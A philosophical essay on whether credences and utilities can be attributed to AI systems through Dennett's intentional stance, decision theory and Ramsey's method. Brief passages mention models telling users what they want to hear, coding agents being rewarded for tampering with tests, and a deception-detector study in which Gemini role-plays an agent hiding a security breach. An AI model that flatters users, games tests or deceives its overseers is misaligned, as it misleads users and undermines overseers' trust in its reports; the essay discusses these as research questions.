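# Attributing Credences and Utilities to AI Systems through the Intentional Stance

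## What does it mean to attribute a credence or a utility to an AI system?

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act reasonably on those beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set it out in 1971. People use it on each other all day, mostly without noticing, and on animals and machines too. Researchers now apply a more exact version to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they report, for instance, that a model is 80% confident in an answer. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and a utility is a number that expresses how strongly an agent prefers an outcome.

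Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the numbers given as an AI system's credences and utilities describe anything inside the system. Part of the disagreement concerns facts about neural networks, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by the same sentence.

### One chess program, three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict the computer's next move.

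One way to predict a chess computer's move is to work from its material state and the laws of nature. Dennett called this the physical stance. An opponent could in principle trace electrical energy through the circuits to work out the move, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. The physical stance is useful when something goes wrong, for example if the computer is unplugged or standing in flood water, because physics then gives the right prediction at once.

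From the design stance, the opponent ignores what the computer is made of and predicts its move by following the program's instructions by hand, assuming that every part works as designed. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as a component that generates strategies and another that tests their consequences. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

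We can still ask which move would be best, given the aims of chess, the rules, and the information the program has about the position, and expect the program to make that move. This is the intentional stance. Dennett (1981) gives a typical prediction in *True Believers*: the computer will not take your knight, because it knows of a line of play that would then lose it a rook, and it does not want that. The prediction doesn't mention the program's code or the electric current in the machine. It assumes that the program plays well, so it goes wrong wherever the program has a blind spot. An opponent who finds a blind spot will do better by assuming that the program is less rational at that point.

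People can change stances, and a computer's opponent, a programmer improving it and a repairman can each take a different stance towards it without contradicting each other. In 1971 Dennett also declined to say that the computer really had beliefs. He wrote that one could call them belief-analogues or information complexes and the calculation would come out the same. Ten years later he held that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own defence.

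### Credence, utility and expected utility

The beliefs and desires in the chess example are all or nothing: the program knows that the rook would fall, and it wants to keep the rook. Many decisions turn on degrees. For these, decision theorists use expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average. For an act $A$, take the utility $U(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$, multiply it by the probability $P_A(o)$ that the act leads to that outcome, and add up the results:

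$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The theory's advice is to choose the act with the highest total.

Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to an agent in any weather. Going without is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Write $p$ for the agent's credence in rain. Then

$$EU(\text{carry}) = 6, \qquad EU(\text{go without}) = 10(1-p) + 0\cdot p = 10 - 10p.$$

Carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility when $6 > 10 - 10p$, that is, when $p$ is above 0.4. At a credence of 0.3, going without is worth 7, so the agent should leave the umbrella at home. At 0.5, going without is worth 5, so the agent should carry it. The probability here is the agent's own degree of belief, so someone who has read a bad forecast can decide reasonably and still get soaked.

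Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities 6, 10 and 0 are meaningful. If we double each utility and add 3, they become 15, 23 and 3, but the agent should still carry the umbrella exactly when its credence in rain exceeds 0.4. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of change. The order of the outcomes is not enough to determine the threshold, because lowering the 6 to a 4 preserves the order but moves the threshold to 0.6. Saying that a system gives an outcome a utility of 6 is therefore meaningless without its other utilities, and a 6 for one agent has no fixed relation to a 6 for another.

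An agent's choices also depend on its credences and utilities together. Suppose the agent detests getting wet, so that rain without an umbrella is worth −10 instead of 0. It should now carry the umbrella at any credence in rain above 0.2. An observer who sees it carrying the umbrella cannot tell from that alone whether it expects rain or just strongly dislikes getting wet.

### What the numbers can claim

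A delivery robot takes a rain cover whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above 40%. An observer who assigns the robot the credences and utilities of the umbrella example might be making any of three claims.

The modest claim is that attributing credences and utilities to the robot helps us predict what it will do. For example, we can predict that it will take the cover tomorrow, when the forecast is 60%. The claim can be true even if the robot contains only an instruction to compare the forecast with 40%.

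A stronger claim is that the numbers describe two actual states of the robot, one that works as confidence in rain and another that works as dislike of getting wet, which together produce its behavior. If a robot with these separate states were given a parcel that water would ruin, it should take the cover at a lower chance of rain without changing its confidence in rain. The robot with the fixed instruction would behave as before.

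Another claim is that the robot *ought* to fit the theory. The axioms of decision theory are rules of consistency for preferences. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A system can break such a rule and still be fairly predictable, and failures of prediction do not refute the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that expected utility theory predicts people's choices badly in many real situations, and that this leaves open whether they should choose as it recommends.

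Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether the beliefs and desires we use to predict a person's behaviour also describe real mental states. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) illustrates the dispute with a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He wants coffee, and he believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. Behaviourists treat this desire and belief as a convenient way to redescribe what he does, while mentalists treat them as states that explain why he does it and are as real as electrons, which also can't be observed directly.

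A strict form of behaviourism in economics holds that two theories are the same if they imply the same choices. Dietrich and List object that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, study pots to develop theories about the people who used them. Dietrich and List also distinguish the mind from the brain, so a mentalist can hold that beliefs are real without expecting psychology to reduce to neurology. The same should apply to machines, so a mentalist about a network's credences need not expect to find "0.7" stored at some address inside it.

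In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that the choice between mentalism and behaviourism depends on the purpose. He holds that mentalism is better for describing agents, but that normative uses of decision theory require the behaviourist interpretation. An argument that a machine's preferences ought to be consistent may therefore require fewer assumptions about its psychology than a claim about what it believes.

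### Do researchers mean it literally?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, asked what researchers mean when they write that a model has a certain confidence in a claim. They concluded that researchers generally mean it literally, and in the mentalist sense. The sentences look like statements of fact, and researchers support them with measurements, which would be odd if they thought there was nothing to measure.

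Keeling and Street then reject two ways of reading the sentences as shorthand. The first is that "the model is 75% confident" abbreviates a statement about which word is likely to come next. This fails because researchers attribute to models confidence about all sorts of things besides sequences of words, such as whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The second is that the phrase abbreviates a statement about useful numbers that engineers can extract from a model. Such numbers only need to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims given 80% turn out true. Keeling and Street reject this reading because several researchers say they want honest models, which report their own confidence accurately, and warn that a model might become calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model has a real confidence that could differ from the one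 it imitates.

Researchers' methods and aims support a mentalist reading of their attributions. A behaviourist in the economists' sense would look for consistent patterns of choice. The researchers Keeling and Street discuss collect stated confidence levels and the frequencies of different answers, and some hope to learn from them how the model processes information, which a summary of choices could not show.

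The argument is convincing for research on honesty but weaker elsewhere. A team that just wants to flag unreliable answers needs only calibration, and Keeling and Street accept that some authors may not mean their attributions literally. The argument is also about what these attributions mean, and an attribution meant literally can still be false. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but call the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that current techniques would measure such credences correctly.

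In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) accepted this way of talking as long as everyone understood it as shorthand. Saying "My phone thinks we're in the car park" does no harm, because nobody tries to reason with the phone. He worried that language models are fluent enough to make people forget they are using a figure of speech. If Keeling and Street have read the literature correctly, many researchers now mean such claims literally, so the claims need the same support as any other literal claim.

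### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of them, it computes for every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long chain of layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the final list for the last token, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token $k$ has score $x_k$, its probability is

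$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. The software then draws one token in a lottery weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network again. Asked who directed *Fight Club*, a model may produce "David" on one pass and "Fincher" on the next. This drawing of tokens is called sampling, and many systems restrict it, for example to the few most probable candidates.

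Temperature can change a token's probability a good deal without changing anything the network has learned. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only tokens with any real chance, and "yes" has a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1. The same scores give "yes" a probability of 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches 1.

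*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) describes two phases of learning. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts what follows, and its parameters are adjusted to make the actual next token more probable. In the later phase, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model towards the higher-rated answers. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this makes models more conversational and better at telling users what they want to hear. After this phase, a high probability for "yes" can partly reflect the raters' preferences as well as patterns in written text.

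Even so, the network only continues text. Shanahan describes a simple way to turn this into a conversation. Before the user's question, the developer adds a preface the user doesn't see. It introduces a dialogue between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, and the model fills in the agent's next line. The agent is a role, or persona, and a different preface can produce a different one. Each new conversation, or session, starts from the same state of the network, with no memory of earlier prompts unless someone supplies that memory in the text.

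### The probability of "yes" and confidence in a claim

Suppose a user asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.7. That probability is for one token, after one prompt, at one temperature. But to say that the system is 70% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is to describe its confidence in a proposition, which stays the same however it is worded.

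The two can easily differ. Keeling and Street point out that the remaining 0.3 need not represent doubt. Some of it may belong to "sure" and "absolutely", which also affirm the claim, and some to "probably", which expresses a different attitude. If the user asks instead whether it is true that Fincher directed the film, the probability of "yes" may change even though the proposition is the same. The probability also depends on the persona. In a script whose hero always lies, a good model should make "no" the likely next word when the true answer is yes.

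It is easy to confuse a percentage that a model writes with the probability that the model would write it. A chatbot may write "I am 70% confident" when the token "70" had only a 0.2 probability of appearing. Neither the stated 70% nor the token probability of 0.2 is by definition a credence.

Shanahan argues that a bare language model has no beliefs at all, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about twinkling. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan infers how a system works from what its makers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A network trained to predict text might likewise come to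 track which sentences are true, because doing so helps it predict.

That reply seems right but incomplete, and Herrmann and Levinstein offer it only as a live hypothesis. Under it, token probabilities can be evidence about a model's credences, if the model has any, without being those credences. Anyone who infers a 70% credence from a token probability of 0.7 still needs to explain how one indicates the other.

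### Which thing has the credence?

A claim like "the system is 70% confident" must also specify what "the system" refers to, and with a language model there are several candidates. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes three that philosophers have already discussed. The first is the model in general, meaning its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second is a physical instance, such as a processor running the model at a given time. The third is the "virtual instance", which this report calls the model in one session. It is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever hardware carries out each step. *Where is the Mind?* favors the session over the weights and the hardware because attention links each token to earlier ones, which gives a conversation something like psychological continuity. It then adds two candidates based on personas, one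 tied to a single instance and one to the model as a whole, and argues that neither is easy to dismiss.

Whether a credence belongs to the weights, the session or the persona affects what counts as a contradiction. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow in one session and 40% in another, with the same information in both. If the credence belongs to the weights, either the model is inconsistent or the measurement is noisy. If it belongs to the session, the two answers are more like two people disagreeing. Or suppose a user asks the model to play a convinced flat-earther, and the character says it is 95% sure the earth is flat. On a persona view, that credence belongs to the character and doesn't conflict with what the ordinary assistant later writes about the earth's shape.

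How to treat temperature also depends on which system the credence is attributed to. Keeling and Street presume that a model's credences would lie in its weights, so they treat the user's choice of temperature as outside interference. They suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary. Someone who attributes the credence to the chatbot as people use it, settings included, could say instead that changing the temperature produces a slightly different system. Shanahan thinks that talk of belief makes sense only for the whole system, although he denies that even a simple question-answering system has beliefs.

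The same goes for utilities, since a preference that the assistant shows in one conversation may be absent from the next. Experimenters often have to choose what they are measuring without discussing the choice. Someone who asks a question in a hundred fresh sessions and averages the answers has, in effect, measured the weights under one prompt and one persona. If half of those sessions gave a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average would be 0.5, which no session gave.

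## When does the intentional stance make an attribution true?

Dennett claimed in 1981 that anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance is a believer. For this reason, *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) counts him among the interpretationists, who hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an interpreter can make sense of as rational in light of them.

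We can set out Dennett's argument in four steps:

1. The intentional stance predicts some systems well, over a wide range of behaviour.
2. It can do this only if their behaviour contains a pattern that lets us describe it more briefly than by listing it.
3. Such a pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it.
4. Having beliefs and desires consists in behaving according to a pattern of this kind.

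Hardly anyone denies the first step for people. The fourth does most of the work and attracts most of the objections.

### What makes a pattern real

In 2009 Dennett wrote that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that this definition makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer.

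Dennett had tried to rule out that reading in *True Believers*. He imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict the motion of every particle on Earth. They can foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders some shares. But countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed something real.

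*Real Patterns* (1991) made the idea more exact. A pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a full listing, even if nobody has found that description. Dennett's main illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that become live or dead by a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid many steps ahead without calculating each cell, and goes wrong only when a glider hits something.

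The same accounting works for a chess program. Suppose it always has 32 legal moves. Recording its choice takes 5 bits, a bit being one yes-or-no answer, so a plain list of 1,000 moves takes 5,000 bits. Now suppose an observer who assumes that the program wants to win predicts 80% of its moves. The observer can note whether each prediction was right and write out the actual move only when it was wrong. If $e$ is the share of wrong predictions, an efficient record of this kind needs on average

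$$c = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) + e\log_2 31$$

bits per move. With $e = 0.2$ that is about 1.7 bits, or 1,700 for the thousand moves. An observer who guesses at random is wrong 31 times in 32, and the formula gives 5 bits again, so there is no saving.

A fair comparison also counts the bits the observer needs to specify the rules of chess and a method of finding good moves. If these take 50,000 bits, the saving of 3.3 bits per move offsets them after about 15,000 moves. A few lucky predictions would save too few bits to offset the theory behind them, so the stance has to predict extensively as well as reliably.

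Two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour, perhaps a simple one with many exceptions and a complicated one with few. Dennett counted both as real because each describes the behaviour more briefly than a full record would. He accepted that there might be no deeper fact about which pattern gives the agent's actual beliefs.

### A lectern, a thermostat, a chess computer and a very large table

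Dennett gives the joking example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The resulting prediction, that the lectern will stay put, is always correct. But the lectern fails at the second step, because we could already predict this without the intentional stance, and "it stays where it is" is shorter than the story about its desires.

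We can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, or just as well by saying that a switch closes below 20 degrees. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that interpretationists such as Dennett add a condition for such cases, which is that attributing beliefs to a thing must explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. A plain thermostat fails this condition because attributing beliefs to it explains it no better. Dennett thought the difference between a thermostat and a believer was one of degree. If we give the thermostat more ways to sense and change the temperature, the switch description gets longer while the belief description stays about the same, but he thought that no single addition turned it into a believer.

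The chess computer passes the first two steps, but it shows that brevity can't be the whole criterion. The program's code reproduces every move, and for a simple program it may well be shorter than a good chess manual. A human opponent still can't use it, because running the code by hand would take years. The intentional stance saves work as well as space, and how much work it saves depends on who is predicting, so the criterion again depends partly on the observer. We may also not want the chess computer to pass. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that a very undemanding account of belief, such as Dennett's, may have to count chess computers as true believers.

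In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave a counterexample to the fourth step. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though its replies are as sensible as a person's.

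The intentional stance compresses the behavior of Block's machine extremely well. Suppose the judge can say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns. The table then has to cover $10^{60}$ conversations, while the Earth contains roughly $10^{50}$ atoms. A short description of what the imaginary speaker believes and wants would replace a table too large to build. So steps one to three hold, and if the fourth is true, the table has beliefs.

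Dennett usually replied to such cases that no such machine could actually exist, so anything we meet that talks this well must work in some other way. But Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, because the fourth step says what belief *consists in*. I think Block is right about this, but his argument weakens interpretationism less than it seems to. Rich, predictable behaviour can still be good evidence of beliefs in any machine that someone could build, because such a machine has to produce its answers more efficiently than the one Block imagined.

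Critics often suspect that language models look up stored answers. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein respond by pointing to an experiment on Othello. Every Othello game opens with one of four moves, and a network trained on games with three of these openings did equally well on games with the fourth. Another network, trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, first memorised its examples, scoring perfectly on those but poorly on new ones. Much later, it learned a general method. By the end of training, neither network was a lookup table. Both results come from narrow tasks, so they don't show how much a large chatbot memorises.

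### Letting the interpreter look inside

Donald Davidson's interpreter, like Dennett's, observes behaviour from outside. Davidson gave the name "radical interpretation" to the task of understanding a speaker from scratch. We can't tell what a stranger believes from what he says until we know what his words mean, and we can't tell what they mean without some idea of what he believes. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right about his surroundings, then working out his beliefs and meanings together. Chatbots write ordinary English, but that doesn't settle what their words mean. It is still an open question whether "I'm fairly sure" means the same thing in a chatbot's output as in ours.

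In 1974, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who is given every physical fact about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain, and must work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that Lewis's interpreter can use the inner workings, whereas Davidson's has only behaviour to go on. Lewis's interpreter could therefore open Block's machine, find the lookup table and withdraw any beliefs they had attributed to it.

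Lewis admitted that nobody could do this for Karl in practice. We can nearly do it for an AI system, because engineers have access to the network's weights, its activity on any input and its training history. Chalmers proposes a third version of the task, in which the interpreter starts from these computational facts and relevant facts about the environment, and solves for the system's attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's goals and judgements as it works. An entry for a chess-playing system might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move will win, with credence 0.8.

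No such log exists, and Chalmers thinks the work will take decades. It would also require a theory of how inner states connect to what they represent. Existing theories mostly draw on two ideas, information and use. On the first, a state represents cats if it correlates with the presence of cats, and on the second, if it directs later processing towards cats.

An experiment on GPT-J, an older language model, illustrates why use matters. Researchers changed part of the network so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if the researchers had changed a belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could use that belief to complete either sentence. The researchers had changed something that functions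 only partly as a belief, but an interpreter limited to the first few questions would have called it a belief.

Chalmers also suggests a way to avoid the argument over whether AI systems have minds. He says a thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, even if it believes and wants nothing in the ordinary sense. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes and thinks they could be useful in explaining AI systems whether or not those systems have minds. That's a sensible policy for engineers, but attributing these states requires less of a system than attributing ordinary beliefs and desires, so anyone who adopts it should not draw conclusions that depend on the ordinary kind.

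### Can good predictions be enough?

Many philosophers would say that even perfect prediction is not enough to make an attribution true. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing something requires an inner state that represents it and plays the right role in producing thought and action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold some view of this sort. On this view, Block's machine lacks beliefs because no part of it represents the subject of the conversation.

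Dennett reversed this order. In *True Believers* he said that we first find that the stance works on something and only then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. He thought a state could only count as a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system. The two sides therefore agree about most ordinary cases but disagree about which fact comes first. In practice, they reach different verdicts when a system's behaviour seems to fit the attribution but its internal workings do not, or when nobody has checked those workings.

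Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations. In the Othello work, researchers gave a network only lists of moves and trained a probe, a small separate model, to read the board from the network's internal activity. The probe identified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so a second experiment provides stronger evidence. Chalmers recounts that when researchers changed the activity for a black tile into the activity for a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

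This is good evidence that one small network has representations, but not that it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a belief must also combine with desires to guide action, and they call the evidence for this inconclusive. They still expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether language models have beliefs. We have less behavioural evidence about a language model than about a person, but far better access to its internal workings.

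### "It only predicts the next word"

Shanahan denies that the simple question-answering systems of 2022 had beliefs, and compares the language model inside them to an encyclopedia. An encyclopedia contains knowledge, but "Wikipedia knew that" is a figure of speech. A belief about the shared world needs to be checked against something outside the speaker. People can do this in many ways, such as looking for themselves, consulting a reference, or arguing with someone who disagrees. A bare language model has no such access. Shanahan adds that his simple chatbot doesn't know that a person is asking the question, even in the looser sense of "know" that the intentional stance allows.

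He said explicitly that this does not rule out beliefs in every system built on a language model. The objection concerns what the whole system can do, so it is much stronger against the 2022 chatbot than against a model that can check its claims using cameras, search engines and software tools.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend attribution as a starting point. They argue that if a pen-pal of many years turned out to be a machine, we would need a reason beyond that fact to take back the beliefs we had attributed to it. They then examine two kinds of reason that sceptics offer.

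Some sceptics take fragile performance as a sign of memorisation. A student who does well only on her own tutor's arithmetic tests has probably memorised the answers, and language models often fail when someone rewords a familiar problem. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models that miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" received the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they had no direct access to its letters. People make systematic mistakes too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the question should have named Noah, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

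Other sceptics say that a model's training already explains its output, so beliefs add nothing to the explanation. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. A person's neurons and her reasons both explain what she does. Likewise, completing "2 + 2 =" is both a word-prediction task and an arithmetic task. "It predicts the next word" also fits any output, so it is little help in predicting what the model will do next. If we say instead that the model has worked out what another character believes, we can predict that it will succeed on a range of other puzzles. They make an exception for reports of conscious experience, which training on human descriptions of experience plausibly does explain away.

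These replies show that the sceptics haven't proved their case, but the replies provide little evidence that a system has any particular belief. They also risk excusing too many failures. If every failure counts as a slip in performance, the attribution no longer predicts anything and, in Dennett's terms, no longer describes the system's behaviour more briefly than a full record would.

### Does a belief have to aim at truth?

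*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that even if a language model contains states that represent the world, those states might not be beliefs, because beliefs have truth as their standard of correctness and other representations need not. If you imagine that you are head chef at a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with your imagining just because you aren't. But if you believe that you are, the falsehood alone makes your belief defective, even if the belief makes you more confident in the kitchen.

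If a model has only gone through pre-training, its inner states function properly when they help it predict its training text. The model may have built a detailed picture of the world while learning to do this. But if a simpler, false picture had helped just as much with prediction, the states that made up that false picture would not be defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with this history doesn't in general have beliefs.

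Hofweber and colleagues see three ways in which a model could acquire them. Developers can fine-tune it with rewards for truthful answers. They can connect it to a camera, so that its states respond to what is there. Or they can choose training text *because* it is true, which makes truth part of the model's purpose in a way that training on text that merely happens to be true would not. None of these is certain to work. For example, human raters reward what they believe to be true, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that this may not be close enough to rewarding what is true.

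The argument about pre-training seems weaker to me than the distinction behind it. A heart's function is to pump blood, although evolution selected hearts only because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a network might track the facts because doing so helps it predict text. If it does, tracking the facts could likewise be the function of some of its states. Truth would still be only a means to prediction, but our own beliefs were a means to reproduction, and we don't usually think this stops truth from being a standard for them.

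The distinction covers a case that the intentional stance can miss. A model writing a novel may need a detailed, consistent picture of the plot. Knowing that picture may let us predict the next chapter very well, but we should not call it the model's view of the world.

### Role-play and beliefs that change with the prompt

Novel-writing is more than a minor exception because it can be hard to tell when a model is doing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines a test of honesty that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The instructions reveal that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a short scene in which the agent snaps to attention, holds the President's gaze and assures him that all is well. The test would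 mark this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation at all. The stage directions suggest fiction, and when they asked several models whether such instructions were likely in real use, the larger, newer ones generally found most of them implausible.

We can use the intentional stance to predict the scene well by assuming that the agent wants to hide the breach and believes that the President can't check. These attributions fit the character, but their predictive success doesn't tell us whether the system producing the text has the same desire and belief. With a human actor, we would look at the rest of his life, where he doesn't act on the character's beliefs and desires. A model in a single session may not produce any behavior outside the role for us to examine.

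In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, though strong contrary evidence could make it stop. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They infer that the first instruction changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, and that mere obedience is a less likely explanation. I'm not convinced that the comparison can settle this, because an obedient system would also respond differently to the two instructions.

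Animals rarely present this problem. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. An experimenter can test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. The test makes sense because the dog still wants the garden when the experimenter changes what it sees. With a language model, a change of wording may alter the apparent beliefs, goal and character all at once, which leaves the experimenter with nothing to hold fixed.

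Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies. One is that each session may be a separate agent, so the session that plays chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another session wrote. This works well for chess and poetry, but badly when two sessions get the same question in slightly different words and give opposite answers. We would then need a new agent for every rewording, and each would have too little behaviour to reveal much of a pattern.

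The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. Almost any answer pleases somebody, so this hypothesis has to predict *which* answer a given user will get. Evidence from inside the model that the unspoken belief stays the same would strengthen the hypothesis a lot. For the unstable cases, Chalmers suggests more modestly that the model lacks a definite belief and leans one way or another depending on the context, as people sometimes do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. Where a model's answers are stable, Chalmers is willing to attribute beliefs, including false ones.

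### What it would take for a coding agent to believe something

Some systems produce much more behavior for the intentional stance to explain than a single answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town whose inhabitants run on a language model. Each inhabitant has a file that stores its observations and plans. One had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. To an observer who didn't know about the party, these many chats would look unrelated. The designers wrote the goal into the file, but the file also makes part of the representationalist's job easy, since anyone can read its contents and see how the program uses them.

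Coding agents now do longer tasks of the same sort. Suppose one sees a test fail, rewrites a function that handles dates, and runs the test again. Does it believe the fault was in that function?

On Dennett's account, an attribution to a coding agent is true if it predicts a good range of what the agent does next, such as which files it opens and what it tries if the new version also fails. The attribution must also predict better than a simple rule like "edit whatever the error message mentions". It would then describe the agent, but only for as long as the pattern lasts, which may be one session. Davidson's interpreter would also require the agent's written explanations to make sense alongside its edits.

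Lewis and Chalmers can accept the same claim provisionally and give it up if the internal facts contradict it. A representationalist first requires a state in the network that carries the information that the date function is faulty and steers the edits. Altering that state must also send the agent to a different function. For Hofweber and colleagues, the state must also have truth as its standard. Training on tests that a program passes or fails may help here, because the result doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, although rewarding the agent for passing tests also rewards tampering with them. Shanahan's demand for something outside the text also seems partly met, since the test fails regardless of what the agent writes about it.

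Goldstein and Levinstein find such agents striking but leave the question open. The user supplies the goal, a new session usually starts with no memory of the last, and training, instructions and prompt may give the agent conflicting aims. I'd give the first point the least weight, because employees get goals from their employers all the time. The last is more serious, because an interpreter has little basis for working out an agent's beliefs unless its aims are fairly settled. Even an interpreter who establishes that the agent believes the date function is faulty has not yet shown that the agent is 70% sure of it.

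## Can the stance deliver numbers as well as beliefs and desires?

If a coding agent believes that a date function is faulty, an observer can predict which file it will open. A credence of 0.7 should also predict how much the agent will risk on being right. An agent that is 70% sure of its repair might run another hour of checks before submitting it, while one that is 95% sure would submit it at once. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to work out a person's credences and utilities from her choices.

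### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's method is a numerical version of the intentional stance. He assumed that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want. Elliott (2017) explains in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* that Ramsey knew this theory had fallen out of favour, but thought it close enough to the truth for deliberate decisions. Ramsey compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is false but still useful.

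Suppose Maria could spend Saturday at a concert, at a film, on a walk or cleaning the oven, and prefers them in that order. The interpreter first asks for her preferences among these outcomes and gambles on them, such as going to the concert if a coin lands heads and cleaning the oven if it lands tails.

The interpreter then needs a proposition that Maria thinks exactly as likely to be true as false. Suppose she doesn't mind whether heads brings the concert and tails the oven, or the other way round. Her credence in heads must then be 0.5, because if she thought heads more likely, she would want heads to bring the concert. This inference also requires heads to be what Ramsey called ethically neutral, meaning that she doesn't care about it for its own sake.

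The coin lets the interpreter compare gaps between utilities. Suppose Maria is indifferent between "concert if heads, oven if tails" and "film if heads, walk if tails". Each outcome has a weight of one half, so the weights cancel and

$$u(\text{concert}) - u(\text{film}) = u(\text{walk}) - u(\text{oven}).$$

To build a scale, the interpreter sets the concert at 100 and the oven at 0. Anything Maria likes exactly as much as an even gamble between them is worth 50, anything halfway between that and the concert is worth 75, and so on. If the film is worth 70, then by the equation above the walk is worth 30.

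Now the interpreter can measure her credence in any other proposition $Q$, for example that a friend's train will be late. The interpreter looks for a sure outcome that she would take in exchange for "concert if $Q$, oven if not". If that outcome is the film, then

$$c(Q) = \frac{u(\text{film}) - u(\text{oven})}{u(\text{concert}) - u(\text{oven})} = \frac{70 - 0}{100 - 0} = 0.7.$$

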